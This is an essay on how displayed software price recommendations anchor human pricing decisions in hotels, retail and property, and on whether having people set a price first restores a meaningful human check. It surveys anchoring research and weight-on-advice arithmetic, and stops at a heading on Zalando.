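# Anchoring on Software Price Recommendations, and Whether Pricing First Restores a Human Check

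## Recommended prices, human approval and how the pull of a displayed number is measured

Pricing software estimates what a seller can charge and shows the result to a person, who then decides the price. Hotels use it for room rates, and retailers use it for clearance markdowns. Online marketplaces suggest prices to sellers, and homeowners look up a computed value before they set an asking price. The displayed number is the *recommended price*, and a person's decision to set a different price is an *override*.

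Firms have a person approve recommended prices partly as a safeguard. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes two failures that occurred when algorithms set prices alone. One algorithm priced a textbook at $23 million, and another priced thousands of products at a penny, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Anyone would catch the textbook error, but a hotel room priced at $220 that should cost $180 is harder to notice. To catch that error, the reviewer needs some idea of the right price that did not come from the software.

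### Hotels, shops and houses

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine small, mostly family-run European hotels that buy price recommendations from an outside company. The company's software computes a price for each room type and arrival date, using every booking, the weather, local events, public holidays, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices. The dashboard shows the manager the recommended price next to the current one. The manager can accept the recommendation with one click, but must open another screen and type in the number to set a different price. No price changes until the manager confirms it. Some vendors offer a looser arrangement in which the software applies changes within an agreed range and asks for approval only outside it.

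A manager of the median hotel would have to set about 300 rates to update the next two months by hand, according to *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, a companion paper on the same nine hotels. Managers often accept every recommendation for a room type for a whole week at once, and the paper attributes 52.2% of all rate updates to these bulk acceptances.

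The manager may also have *private information*, meaning facts relevant to the price that the software does not use. Garcia and his co-authors give the example of a hotel whose chef is on leave. The vendor trains its clients to report local news about demand, so some of what a manager knows reaches the software.

At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, one manager per country sets the markdowns during clearance sales, usually for hundreds of prices every week. Pricing software forecasts demand and searches for the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the rest of the sale. It then displays a price and a revenue forecast for each category of clothes. The manager can overrule the price, and the software then recomputes the forecast. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries.

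House sales are a less exact example. The American property site Zillow publishes a computed value for each home, the Zestimate, which both buyers and sellers can see. It is an estimate of value and not strictly advice on what to ask, but it plays the same role in the seller's decision. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, found that listing and selling outcomes respond to the Zestimate, and that Zillow's algorithm quickly revises the Zestimate once a home goes on the market or sells. So when an asking price and a Zestimate agree, the Zestimate may have been revised toward the asking price.

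### Anchoring, advice and the easy click

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) named anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

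People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the sequence written from 8 down to 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently extrapolated from their first few multiplications. A manager's own first price can likewise keep later judgments too close to it.

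A wheel of fortune contains no information about Africa, so any effect its number has on an answer is an error. But a recommended price draws on bookings and competitors' rates that the manager may not have looked at. *Anchoring* here therefore means only the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate, beyond what the information in that number justifies. The economist Jason Collins uses this distinction to criticize research on artificial intelligence in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025). He points out that someone bidding for a four-bedroom house does well to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. He objects to studies that tell participants a system is 85% accurate, give them less accurate predictions, and then call their trust a bias. The objection seems right, because if people have good grounds to rely on a number, relying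 on it is not irrational just because it turned out to be wrong.

Saving effort is a separate reason to accept a recommended price. A manager can believe $220 is too high and accept it anyway, because changing it to $200 is not worth the trouble with 299 rates still to go. The displayed price then works as a default, changing what guests pay but not what the manager thinks the room is worth. A better screen layout might fix this problem without correcting the judgment of a manager whose estimate has shifted toward the displayed price.

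### Three ways to order the work

In an invented example, a hotel manager looks at the bookings for a Saturday in May and would charge $180 for a standard room. This is the manager's *own price*, the price a person would set, or has recorded, without seeing the recommended one. The software computes a recommended price of $220.

In a *software-first* design, the manager sees the $220 before forming any price and may never arrive at the $180. The hotels and Zara both use this design. In a *price-first* design, the manager enters $180, then sees $220 and may revise. Under *separate pricing*, the manager and the software price the room independently, and a rule or a second person settles the difference. Averaging the two prices would give $200.

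Researchers outside pricing use other names for the same arrangements. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two workflows for veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. In the "one-step" workflow, the software's findings appeared with the image. In the "two-step" workflow, the radiologist recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the two orders AI-first and human-first.

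Price-first and separate pricing both begin with an independent number, but only price-first then shows the person another number and lets them revise their own. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analyses a Norwegian television game show that has both elements. The contestant, the advisers and the viewers at home all have the same 30 seconds to estimate, say, how far a cow walks in a day, which keeps the advisers and viewers from anchoring on the contestant's answer. The estimates are separate at this stage, but a contestant who then asks for advice hears another number and may change the answer, as in a price-first design.

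### Weight on advice and the anchoring index

Suppose the manager in the example works price-first, sees $220 and settles on $210. The usual measure of how far the software moved the price is the *weight on advice*, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight on advice = (final price − own price) / (recommended price − own price)

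Here the weight is (210 − 180) / (220 − 180) = 30/40 = 0.75, so the manager moved three quarters of the way toward the software's price. A weight of 0 means that the manager ignored the software, 1 means that the manager copied its price, and 0.5 means that both prices counted equally.

The weight can fall above 1 or below 0. A final price of $230 gives 1.25, and a final price of $170, which moves away from the advice, gives −0.25. Researchers commonly trim such values to 1 and 0, which can hide overreaction. If the manager's own price had also been $220, the same as the recommendation, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined, so cases of agreement drop out of the calculation. When the two prices differ by only a dollar or two, small changes in the final price can produce very large weights.

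Averages can also mislead because they hide how people used the advice in each case. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a meta-analysis that puts the mean weight on advice at 0.39, but add that individual answers tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. People often choose either their own number or the advised one instead of blending them. An average of 0.75 across four rooms could come from a manager who moved three quarters of the way each time, or from one who copied the software's price for three rooms and ignored it for the fourth. The difference matters to anyone worried about the software's errors.

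Weight on advice requires an own price, which a software-first design does not produce. The *anchoring index* gets around this by comparing groups of people who see different numbers:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high number − average estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number)

For the wheel of fortune, the median estimates were 25 and 45 for the numbers 10 and 65, so the ratio is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. Zero would mean that the numbers had no effect, and 1 that the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) improved this kind of measurement by adding a calibration group, which estimates the same quantities without seeing an anchor. They set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. A hotel chain could similarly have some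 managers price a set of rooms with the software switched off. That would show the average price managers set on their own, but not what any manager who saw the software's price would have set without it.

The anchoring index isolates anchoring only when the displayed numbers are uninformative. If a chain showed half its managers $200 and the other half $240 for identical rooms, and their average prices came out at $204 and $228, the index would be 24/40 = 0.6. Some of that 0.6 would reflect reasonable trust in software that is usually well informed. Weight on advice has the same limitation. In the running example, if the information behind the $220 recommendation justified a weight of 0.5, the manager should have stopped at $200, and the last $10 of the move to $210 is anchoring. If it justified 0.9, the right price was $216 and the manager moved too little. Judging the manager's actual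 weight of 0.75 therefore requires some standard for the justified weight.

Researchers do not always observe this limit. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a software prediction. The prediction counted nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and they took this to confirm anchoring bias. Yet the prediction improved accuracy overall, and in the same paper they describe a weight of 50% on independent, well-meant advice as generally rational. In a study by Pálfi and colleagues, general practitioners gave an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk an average weight of 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues interpret that weight as a moderate anchoring effect, while Løhre and Halkjelsvik interpret it as a sign that doctors discount advice less than most people do.

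### Why a high acceptance rate reveals so little

Most companies have neither measure. They have a log of recommended and final prices, from which they can compute how often managers accept the recommendation. Suppose the log contains four rooms, each with a recommended price and a final price of $220.

| What happened at the desk | Own price | Weight on advice | Anchoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager had independently arrived at $220 | $220 | undefined | No |
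| The manager had good reason to think the software better informed, and deferred | $180 | 1 | No |
| The manager still thought $180 right but did not open the second screen | $180 | 1 | No |
| Seeing $220 made $220 feel right, beyond what the software's record warranted | $180 | 1 | Yes |

The four rooms look identical in the log. Recording people's own prices would distinguish the first room, but the other three would all still have a weight of 1. Telling those three apart would require changing the conditions, for instance by making acceptance as laborious as an override, or by displaying numbers of known and differing quality.

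In the winter 2010 clearance sales, managers accepted 61.0% of recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca state that they cannot know whether an accepted price matched the one the manager already had in mind or replaced it. The median recommended markdown was also zero, so at least half of the recommendations were to leave the price unchanged, and following those looks the same in the data as doing nothing.

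The hotel figures are more striking but no easier to interpret. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in 84% of cases in the main sample, which covers rooms whose price had previously matched the software's, and in 66.5% of cases in the full data. In the main sample, the copying rate rose to 95% when the recommended price had moved by more than 10%. Garcia and colleagues explain this by effort, though it could also be read as strong anchoring. In their account, a large change in the recommendation prompts even busy managers to act, and busy managers accept the recommended price with one click. The copying rate also depends on whether it is measured against price changes or against recommendations. Recommendations changed about once a week, but managers changed prices only about once every 35 days, so they ignored most recommendations even though they usually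 copied the recommended price when they made a change.

That may be why the trade press reports opposite facts. Hospitality Net's *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it* describes acceptance as "close to universal" and approval as a reflex, while PhocusWire's *Why AI pricing fails hotels* reports that revenue managers override the software often more than half the time. Neither article supports a conclusion about anchoring.

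A low acceptance rate would not show that managers judge prices independently either. The manager who went from $180 to $210 moved three quarters of the way to the software's number, yet the log records this as an override, which counts as independent judgment. Overrides also don't always come from private information. HSMAI's *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024), from a hotel sales and marketing association, describes managers who reject a high recommendation because it clashes with their sense of an acceptable rate.

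The order in which information is presented may matter. In an experiment on product ratings, *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI-written summary swayed people more when it came before customers' reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. This result may not apply to pricing a room, and a stronger influence is not necessarily harmful. A hotel or shop needs its staff to provide a *real check*, a review that stops a useful share of the software's wrong prices without discarding too many of its right ones. People disagree about which order of pricing provides one. Some would have the manager commit to a price, say $180, before seeing the software's $220. Others would show the $220 immediately because they think it is usually the better price. A third group would keep the two prices separate and use a rule to combine them.

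## The case for having people set a price before they see the software's

A manager's approval of $220 for the Saturday in May is evidence that $220 is right only if the manager would have been less likely to approve a wrong price. People who favour pricing first think that managers who have already seen the software's price are often as likely to approve a wrong price as a right one. A manager who starts from $220 looks for reasons it could be right, and these are easy to find, such as a concert in town or a competitor charging $235. There may be equally good reasons to charge $180, but the manager has no prompt to look for them.

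An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the software prices 100 rooms and gets 10 of them wrong. One manager, who already has a price in mind for each room, approves 80 of the 90 right prices and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 83 approved prices, 3.6% are wrong. Another manager starts from the displayed numbers and approves 88 of the right prices and 9 of the wrong ones. Now 9.3% of the approved prices are wrong, barely better than the 10% the hotel would have had with no review at all. In general:

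odds that an approved price is wrong = odds before review × (share of wrong prices approved / share of right prices approved)

The fraction in brackets is about 0.34 for the manager with prices in mind and 0.92 for the other. If it were 1, approval would carry no information. The manager with prices in mind also rejected 10 good prices, while the other rejected 2, so this kind of review is worthwhile only if wrong prices cost the hotel enough to outweigh the extra rejections.

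### Why pricing mistakes are hard to notice

Nobody observes the correct price of a hotel room. If the room sells at $220, the hotel doesn't learn whether the guest would have paid $240, and if the room stays empty, the cause may have been bad weather rather than the price. Occupancy forecasts can be checked because the hotel later knows how many guests came, so Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, could compare managers' changes to those forecasts with actual occupancy. A manager who approves poor prices has no such outcome to check them against, and can go on approving them for years.

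Hotel software also produces far more forecasts than staff could work out themselves, and checking whether a number looks acceptable is much quicker than producing one. The software generally forecasts demand first and then computes prices from the forecast, and most systems let the manager change the forecast in between. Koupriouchina collected about 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels over three years, along with 228,649 changes by managers, or roughly one change for every 88 forecasts. This ratio does not measure anchoring, because many forecasts presumably needed no change.

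People may also prefer a ready-made number when working one out is hard. Black (1997), in *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited*, found that expert property negotiators often gave little weight to pricing information that was hard to process, and based their expectations on the seller's asking price.

### Insufficient adjustment

Psychologists have two main explanations of anchoring, and they have different implications for pricing first. The older one, proposed by Tversky and Kahneman, is *insufficient adjustment*. The manager starts at $220, decides that it is too high, tries $210, and continues until the price seems acceptable. If any price from $170 to $200 would seem acceptable, a manager who starts at $220 stops near $200, while one who starts at $150 stops near $170. Both adjust in the right direction, but they stop at the first acceptable price instead of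 looking for the best one.

On this account, a manager who first records a price of $180 starts from that number instead of the software's $220. When the software's price appears, the manager adjusts upward from $180 and again stops too soon. Final prices should therefore end up closer to the manager's own price, whether or not that price was any good. This is an improvement if the manager looked properly at the bookings first, but a hurried guess typed in to get to the next screen would also become the anchor.

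The evidence for this account has weakened. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, point to a result from Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment that the account cannot explain. The experimenters had chosen the high anchor so that 15% of the calibration group's estimates were above it. When a second group was asked whether the true value was above or below that anchor, far more than 15% said above. They had not yet given an estimate, so the anchor had influenced them before there was anything to adjust.

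The account also implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, since they have less time to move away from it. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in four studies with 898 people and could not confirm it. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies where people answered in unusual ways, such as on a visual scale. The researchers recommend discarding the model in its current form, though they expect some other adjustment model to do better.

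### Selective recall

The other explanation is that the number changes which facts come to mind. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, illustrate this with the question of whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. People answer by testing the possibility that the average is 40,000 marks, searching their memory for facts that would fit, such as the even higher price of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts are then easier to recall, so when people have to name their own figure, they base it mostly on expensive cars. Similarly, a manager asking whether $220 is right for a Saturday in May would think of the concert and last year's sold-out weekend, and might forget that the chef is on leave.

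Chapman and Johnson describe some direct evidence of this. In one experiment, people judged whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, then tried to recognise words as quickly as possible. Those who had seen 5°C were faster with words like "snow", and those who had seen 20°C were faster with words like "sun".

Chapman and Johnson's own experiments come closer to the claim about reviewers. The researchers asked people whether the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election was higher or lower than the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for an estimate. Before estimating, some listed a reason that fitted the number, some listed a reason against it, and some listed nothing. The digits influenced people who gave a supporting reason or no reason, but had no significant effect on those who gave an opposing one.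 People probably think of supporting reasons without being asked, so a request for one adds nothing.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tried the same remedy on professionals. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to the workplaces of 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience, and asked whether the dented car was still worth repairing. He gave the mileage and the year, and mentioned that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks or, to other experts, about 5,000 marks. An independent expert had valued it between 3,300 marks (what a dealer would pay) and 4,500 marks (what a dealer would charge). The experts could inspect the car, and its owner was plainly no authority on its value, yet his number still affected their estimates. The effect was smaller when the experts listed arguments against his number. The researchers acknowledge that some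 of the mechanics may have been polite to a possible customer, whereas a manager has no reason to be polite to software.

Knowing a price can also bias the evidence people choose. Property valuers usually work from the recent sale prices of similar properties, so their choice of properties matters a great deal. Gallimore and Wolverton (1997), in *Price‐knowledge‐induced bias*, found that American and British valuers who knew a property's price could choose less suitable comparisons as well as arrive at a biased value. This is a serious problem for any review that relies on written justifications, because a valuer can document all the comparisons and still have picked them to fit the price.

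If selective recall is the cause, pricing first should help, because the manager gathers facts about the room before the $220 can influence which facts she remembers. But Chapman and Johnson predicted that people who had already listed an item's features would be more susceptible to an anchor, because they would have more features to choose from when looking for ones that fitted the number, and their fifth experiment confirmed this. A manager who thinks carefully about a room and then sees $220 might therefore find it easier to justify $220. The result may not carry over to a manager who commits to a price instead of just listing features, but it does suggest that she should write down an actual number. The selective-recall account also supports a simpler remedy, which is to show the recommended price at once and ask for one reason why it might be wrong.

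The selective recall explanation also has problems. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and others that reports failures to replicate one of the theory's key results, and a 2021 paper by Bahník whose title states that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor. Anchoring is much better established than either explanation of it. There can still be a case for pricing first without a settled explanation, but predictions about how well it should work are uncertain as a result.

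Warnings are a less promising alternative. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which an explicit warning did not reduce anchoring, even when it included the direction of the bias. Rejecting a number as absurd may not help either. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes a study in which researchers asked people whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. Such extreme numbers influenced later estimates as much as plausible ones did. By the same logic, a manager who dismisses a recommendation of $900 as absurd may still set a higher price than they would have without seeing it.

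### Estate agents and a listing price

The best-known experiment on professional pricing is by Northcraft and Neale (1987), and Plous gives its results in detail. Dozens of estate agents toured one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. They had twenty minutes to look around and a ten-page packet with the usual information, including recent sales nearby. The packets were identical except for the listing price, which ranged from about 12% below the house's appraised value to about 12% above it. The agents then estimated what the house was worth and what it should sell for. These are the average answers for the house with an appraised value of $135,000:

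| Listing price shown | Agents' estimate of appraised value | Agents' recommended selling price |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $117,745 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $127,836 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $128,530 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | $130,981 |

The agents' estimates rose by $14,550 between the lowest and highest listing prices, which were $30,000 apart, giving an anchoring index of about 0.49. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Some may have been unwilling to admit using it, but Plous thinks many were unaware of its influence. If so, asking managers whether the software influenced them would reveal little.

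Nearly all of the increase in the average estimate came between the listing prices of $119,900 and $129,900, which the single index doesn't show. From there to $149,900, the listing price rose by $20,000 and the estimated value by only $1,982, an index of about 0.10. The agents seem to have resisted high listing prices fairly well and followed the low one. For a hotel, this would mean a manager's review is worse at catching room prices that are too low than ones that are too high, although one house is weak evidence for this.

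A listing price is also real information, and the seller may know something about the house, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 0.49 was error. But the agents had an unusually good basis for their own judgment, because they had seen the house and had data on nearby sales. It is hard to see why the asking price should have added $12,568 to their valuation.

### Property professionals in Poland and students in Sweden

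Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, ran a larger version online with 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics. They first had five experts value an apartment from a short description with no price attached. The experts' average was 217,000 złoty, with a standard deviation of about 13,000. Kazak and colleagues then set their anchors six standard deviations below and above this average, at 139,000 and 295,000 złoty, and added one of the two to the description as the "proposed property price". The 90 people who saw the low number gave an average value of 195,882 złoty, and the 80 who saw the high number gave 267,508. The anchoring index is therefore:

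(267,508 − 195,882) / (295,000 − 139,000) = 71,626/156,000 ≈ 0.46

A few very high answers raised this figure, and the group medians of 190,000 and 252,750 give an index of about 0.40. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reported an index of 0.67 for estate agents in an earlier experiment.

The Polish respondents had less information than the agents in Tucson. They never saw the apartment, and the researchers deliberately left out its location, so a sensible valuer might have taken the proposed price as a clue to the neighbourhood. Part of the 0.46 is probably reasonable inference. Still, the experts who saw no price mostly agreed with one another, which suggests that the description was enough to reach a fairly stable value. Respondents who recorded their own price before reading the proposed one, in the last sentence of the form,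 would presumably have given similar values, but Kazak and colleagues did not include such a group. Neither did Northcraft and Neale, so both experiments measured anchoring without testing whether pricing first reduces it. Evidence on that has to come from experiments that vary the order of display, most of them outside pricing.

Palm and Bengtsson (2026), in *Anchor effects in appraisals*, found an exception among engineering students. They randomly inserted a low or a high number into the final exams of valuation courses at two Swedish universities, where students had to appraise a property from comparable sales. The number significantly affected students with a social science background but not the engineering students, who were training as surveyors. Palm and Bengtsson attribute the difference to the engineers' habit of working through a model. If they are right, this indirectly supports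 pricing first, because a student who completes the calculation produces a number independent of the one in the question. However, people who choose engineering may already differ from other students, and the inserted number may still have affected the engineers even though the effect was not statistically significant.

### Hotel managers and the screen

The experiment closest to hotel pricing concerns forecasts. In *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, Schwartz and Cohen (2004) gave 57 experienced revenue managers the same computer forecasts of occupancy on four interfaces, which were either fast or slow and either did or did not include a chart. Managers with a slow computer and no chart adjusted the forecasts least, about half as much as those with a fast computer and a chart. Managers with a slow computer and a chart adjusted them most.

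Everyone saw the same forecasts, so differences in what the managers knew about demand are unlikely to explain the pattern. Some of what looks like expert judgment in a log of overrides may therefore be a response to what the screen displayed. Speed had no consistent effect, however. Taking longer went with fewer adjustments when there was no chart and more when there was one, which neither explanation of anchoring predicts. The experiment shows that managers' corrections are easily swayed, which is a reason to collect their judgment before they see the software's output, but it does not show that they anchored on the forecast. Koupriouchina also warns against generalising from a small experiment on simulated data.

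A companion paper on the same managers, *Subjective Estimates of Occupancy Forecast Uncertainty by Hotel Revenue Managers* (2008), reports that their uncertainty about a forecast was unrelated to its accuracy. If managers feel as sure of their bad numbers as of their good ones, having them record their own price only when they feel unsure would pick out the wrong rooms.

### Software advice under time pressure

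Experiments with listing prices use numbers from sellers or researchers. The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues instead used real software that was sometimes wrong, though the task was medical. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and the software was very accurate on about half of them. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's number 0.44.

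Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the experts gave more weight to the software's number (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own estimate (0.50, down from 0.57). A manager with 300 rates to update is in a similar hurry, which is a reason to get the manager's price first. However, some of the shift toward the software was probably sensible, though the study doesn't show how much. The experts' unaided estimates were also worse under time pressure, missing the true percentage by 15.3 points on average instead of 13.6, and people should give more weight to a second opinion when their own judgment becomes less reliable.

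More worryingly, the software sometimes led experts to the wrong side of a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert's answer crossed the threshold to the software's side. The change corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38, or 7% of assisted estimates, as automation bias, meaning undue trust in a machine's output. Time pressure did not make such cases more frequent, but it raised their average error from 19.4 to 27.8 points.

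These 38 expert answers were all right before the software's number appeared, so in principle the experts could have noticed the conflict by comparing that number with a recorded first estimate. They had recorded one two weeks earlier, but the study was not designed to have them weigh it against the software's number. No one assessed the images a second time without the software, and experts often disagree with themselves when they repeat a difficult estimate, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

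### Does expertise protect people?

Much of the evidence suggests that expertise does not prevent anchoring, so hotel managers who know their market may still need protection from the influence of the software's price. Loschelder and colleagues (2016) list estate agents, car experts and experienced judges as groups in which researchers have found anchoring similar to that of non-experts. Kazak and colleagues conclude that anchoring affected their respondents regardless of experience.

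That last conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Kazak and colleagues pooled both groups and looked for a correlation between years of experience and valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. If experience protected people, experienced valuers would overshoot the expert value by less after the high number and undershoot it by less after the low one, and these differences would largely cancel out in the pooled data. Protection would show up instead as a narrower spread of errors, and Kazak and colleagues do report noticeably more variation among people with five years' experience or less. More experienced experts also relied less on the software in the pathology study. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15.

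The best evidence for protection against anchoring comes from two experiments with property appraisers. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant piece of industrial land. Some of them also saw an anonymous expert's earlier valuation. Their values were closer to it than the others' were, but the difference was not statistically significant. Diaz had expected a strong effect and concluded that anchoring may be subtler than people generally believe.

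These appraisers were working in areas they knew. Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, repeated the test with appraisers working in an unfamiliar area, and the anonymous expert's value did influence them. Familiarity with the market seems to have protected appraisers in a way that general professional skill did not. Being influenced was not necessarily an error, though, because an appraiser who does not know an area has good reason to listen to someone who may.

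Supporters of pricing first can accept both findings. An appraiser who knows the area probably has a value in mind before reading anyone else's, which is what a price-first design would require. But the findings also limit what the design can achieve. A manager covering for a colleague at an unfamiliar hotel is the most likely to be swayed by the software's $220, but that manager's own price is also the least reliable. Pricing first has more to offer a manager who knows the hotel well but would not otherwise stop to think about the 250th rate of the afternoon.

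## The case that following the displayed price is usually sensible

The manager who would have charged $180, saw $220 and settled on $210 may have learned something from the software's price. The software counted every booking and checked every competitor's rate, while the manager spent a minute or two on the room. If the software's price is usually closer to the right one, a sensible manager moves most of the way toward it, and a procedure that encourages managers to stick to their first price will make prices worse. People who take this view often add that firms lose more money when managers override good prices than when they approve bad ones. The point about learning is mostly arithmetic, but the claim about money depends on field evidence, which is more mixed.

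### How much weight the software deserves

Suppose the manager's prices and the software's are both right on average, though individual prices miss. The manager's typical error is $20 and the software's is $10, where the typical error is the standard deviation of the gap between a price and the right price. If the manager puts a weight *w* on the software, then:

final price = (1 − w) × own price + w × recommended price

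The final price combines the two errors in the same proportions. If the errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is:

(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10² = 400(1 − w)² + 100w²

This is smallest when 400(1 − w) = 100w, so the error-minimising weight is:

w = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

The manager should move four fifths of the way from $180 to $220, which gives $212. The manager in the example stopped at $210, three quarters of the way. On these assumptions there was no anchoring, because the manager moved slightly less than the information justified.

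The last $2 hardly matters, because the typical error of the final price is $8.94 with a weight of 0.8 on the software's price and $9.01 with a weight of 0.75. Copying the software's price gives a typical error of $10, and ignoring it gives $20. Splitting the difference gives $11.18, which is worse than copying.

Independent errors are unlikely, though. The manager and the software look at many of the same bookings and competitors' rates, so a competitor's badly chosen price can mislead both. Software can also pick up errors from people, as when Zillow revises a Zestimate toward the asking price. If σ₁ is the manager's typical error, σ₂ is the software's and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes:

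w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the weight on the software's price is (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200) = 300/300 = 1. The manager should copy the software, because the manager's $180 adds no useful information to the software's $220. At higher correlations the weight rises above 1. At 0.7, for example, it is 260/220, or about 1.18, and the best estimate is about $227. A manager far below the software has probably made the same mistake as the software, but a larger one, so the right price is likely to be above both.

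People don't seem to make this correction. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring and co-authors, who found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the correlation between the two. In the hotel example, both mistakes would leave the manager too close to $180. A manager who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would give the software's recommendation a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 1. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own judgment than to distrust of the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of the overlap between human and AI information, in which a recommendation's value depends partly on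 what it adds to what a person already knows.

None of these studies is about pricing, and a hotel would struggle to apply the formula because nobody observes the right price of a room, so the hotel can't know whether the typical errors are $20 and $10. If the errors were reversed, and independent, the best weight would be 0.2. The manager should then have stopped at $188, and moving to $210 would have been a serious mistake.

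### Is it a bias to trust software that turns out to be wrong?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, say that people who work with AI are prone to being "irrationally anchored" to its decisions. They asked online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, with a statistical model's prediction on the screen. They told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match that figure. In the 36 cases that followed, they reversed eight of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%.

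The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. Those with 25 seconds rejected the reversed predictions more often, and Rastogi and colleagues concluded that time helps people move away from an anchor. Collins notes that the result was barely significant and that the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. He adds that workers may defer to the model by default and disagree only after spotting a clear reason to, which would not be adjustment away from an anchor.

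The second experiment is more like work at a pricing desk, because the workers had information that the model lacked. Rastogi and colleagues retrained the model without three facts about each student, including hours of study, but left those facts on the workers' screens. The model was now right about 60% of the time, but the workers were again told it was right 85% of the time. When the model was wrong, workers who never saw its predictions did better than workers who saw them. The researchers took this as evidence that anchoring does harm.

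These are the experiments behind Collins's objection to calling such trust a bias, and a short calculation supports him. Suppose a worker would be right 60% of the time alone, believes the model is right 85% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the model is:

(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 0.34/0.43 ≈ 0.79

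The worker should usually defer. But if the model's accuracy is really 60%, the same calculation gives 0.5, and deferring is no better than tossing a coin. The workers reasoned sensibly from an accuracy figure that was wrong.

Collins also points out that when the model was right, workers who saw its predictions did much better than those who did not. Across the time limits, when workers followed wrong predictions less often, they also followed right ones less often, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Giving workers more time therefore did not make them a real check on the model.

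A hotel manager who trusts pricing software because its vendor advertises large revenue gains is in much the same position as the workers, who behaved sensibly. But even if that trust is reasonable, the hotel still charges the wrong price when the software's recommendation is wrong.

Collins goes further and argues that people usually adjust too much. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people could choose to use a statistical model and alter its estimates. Those who could move each estimate by up to 10 points did about as well as the unaltered model, while those who could change ten estimates did worse. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and co-authors, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But the meta-analysis result doesn't show whether people overruled good software or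 capable people deferred to bad software, since either mistake could make a team do worse than its better member.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

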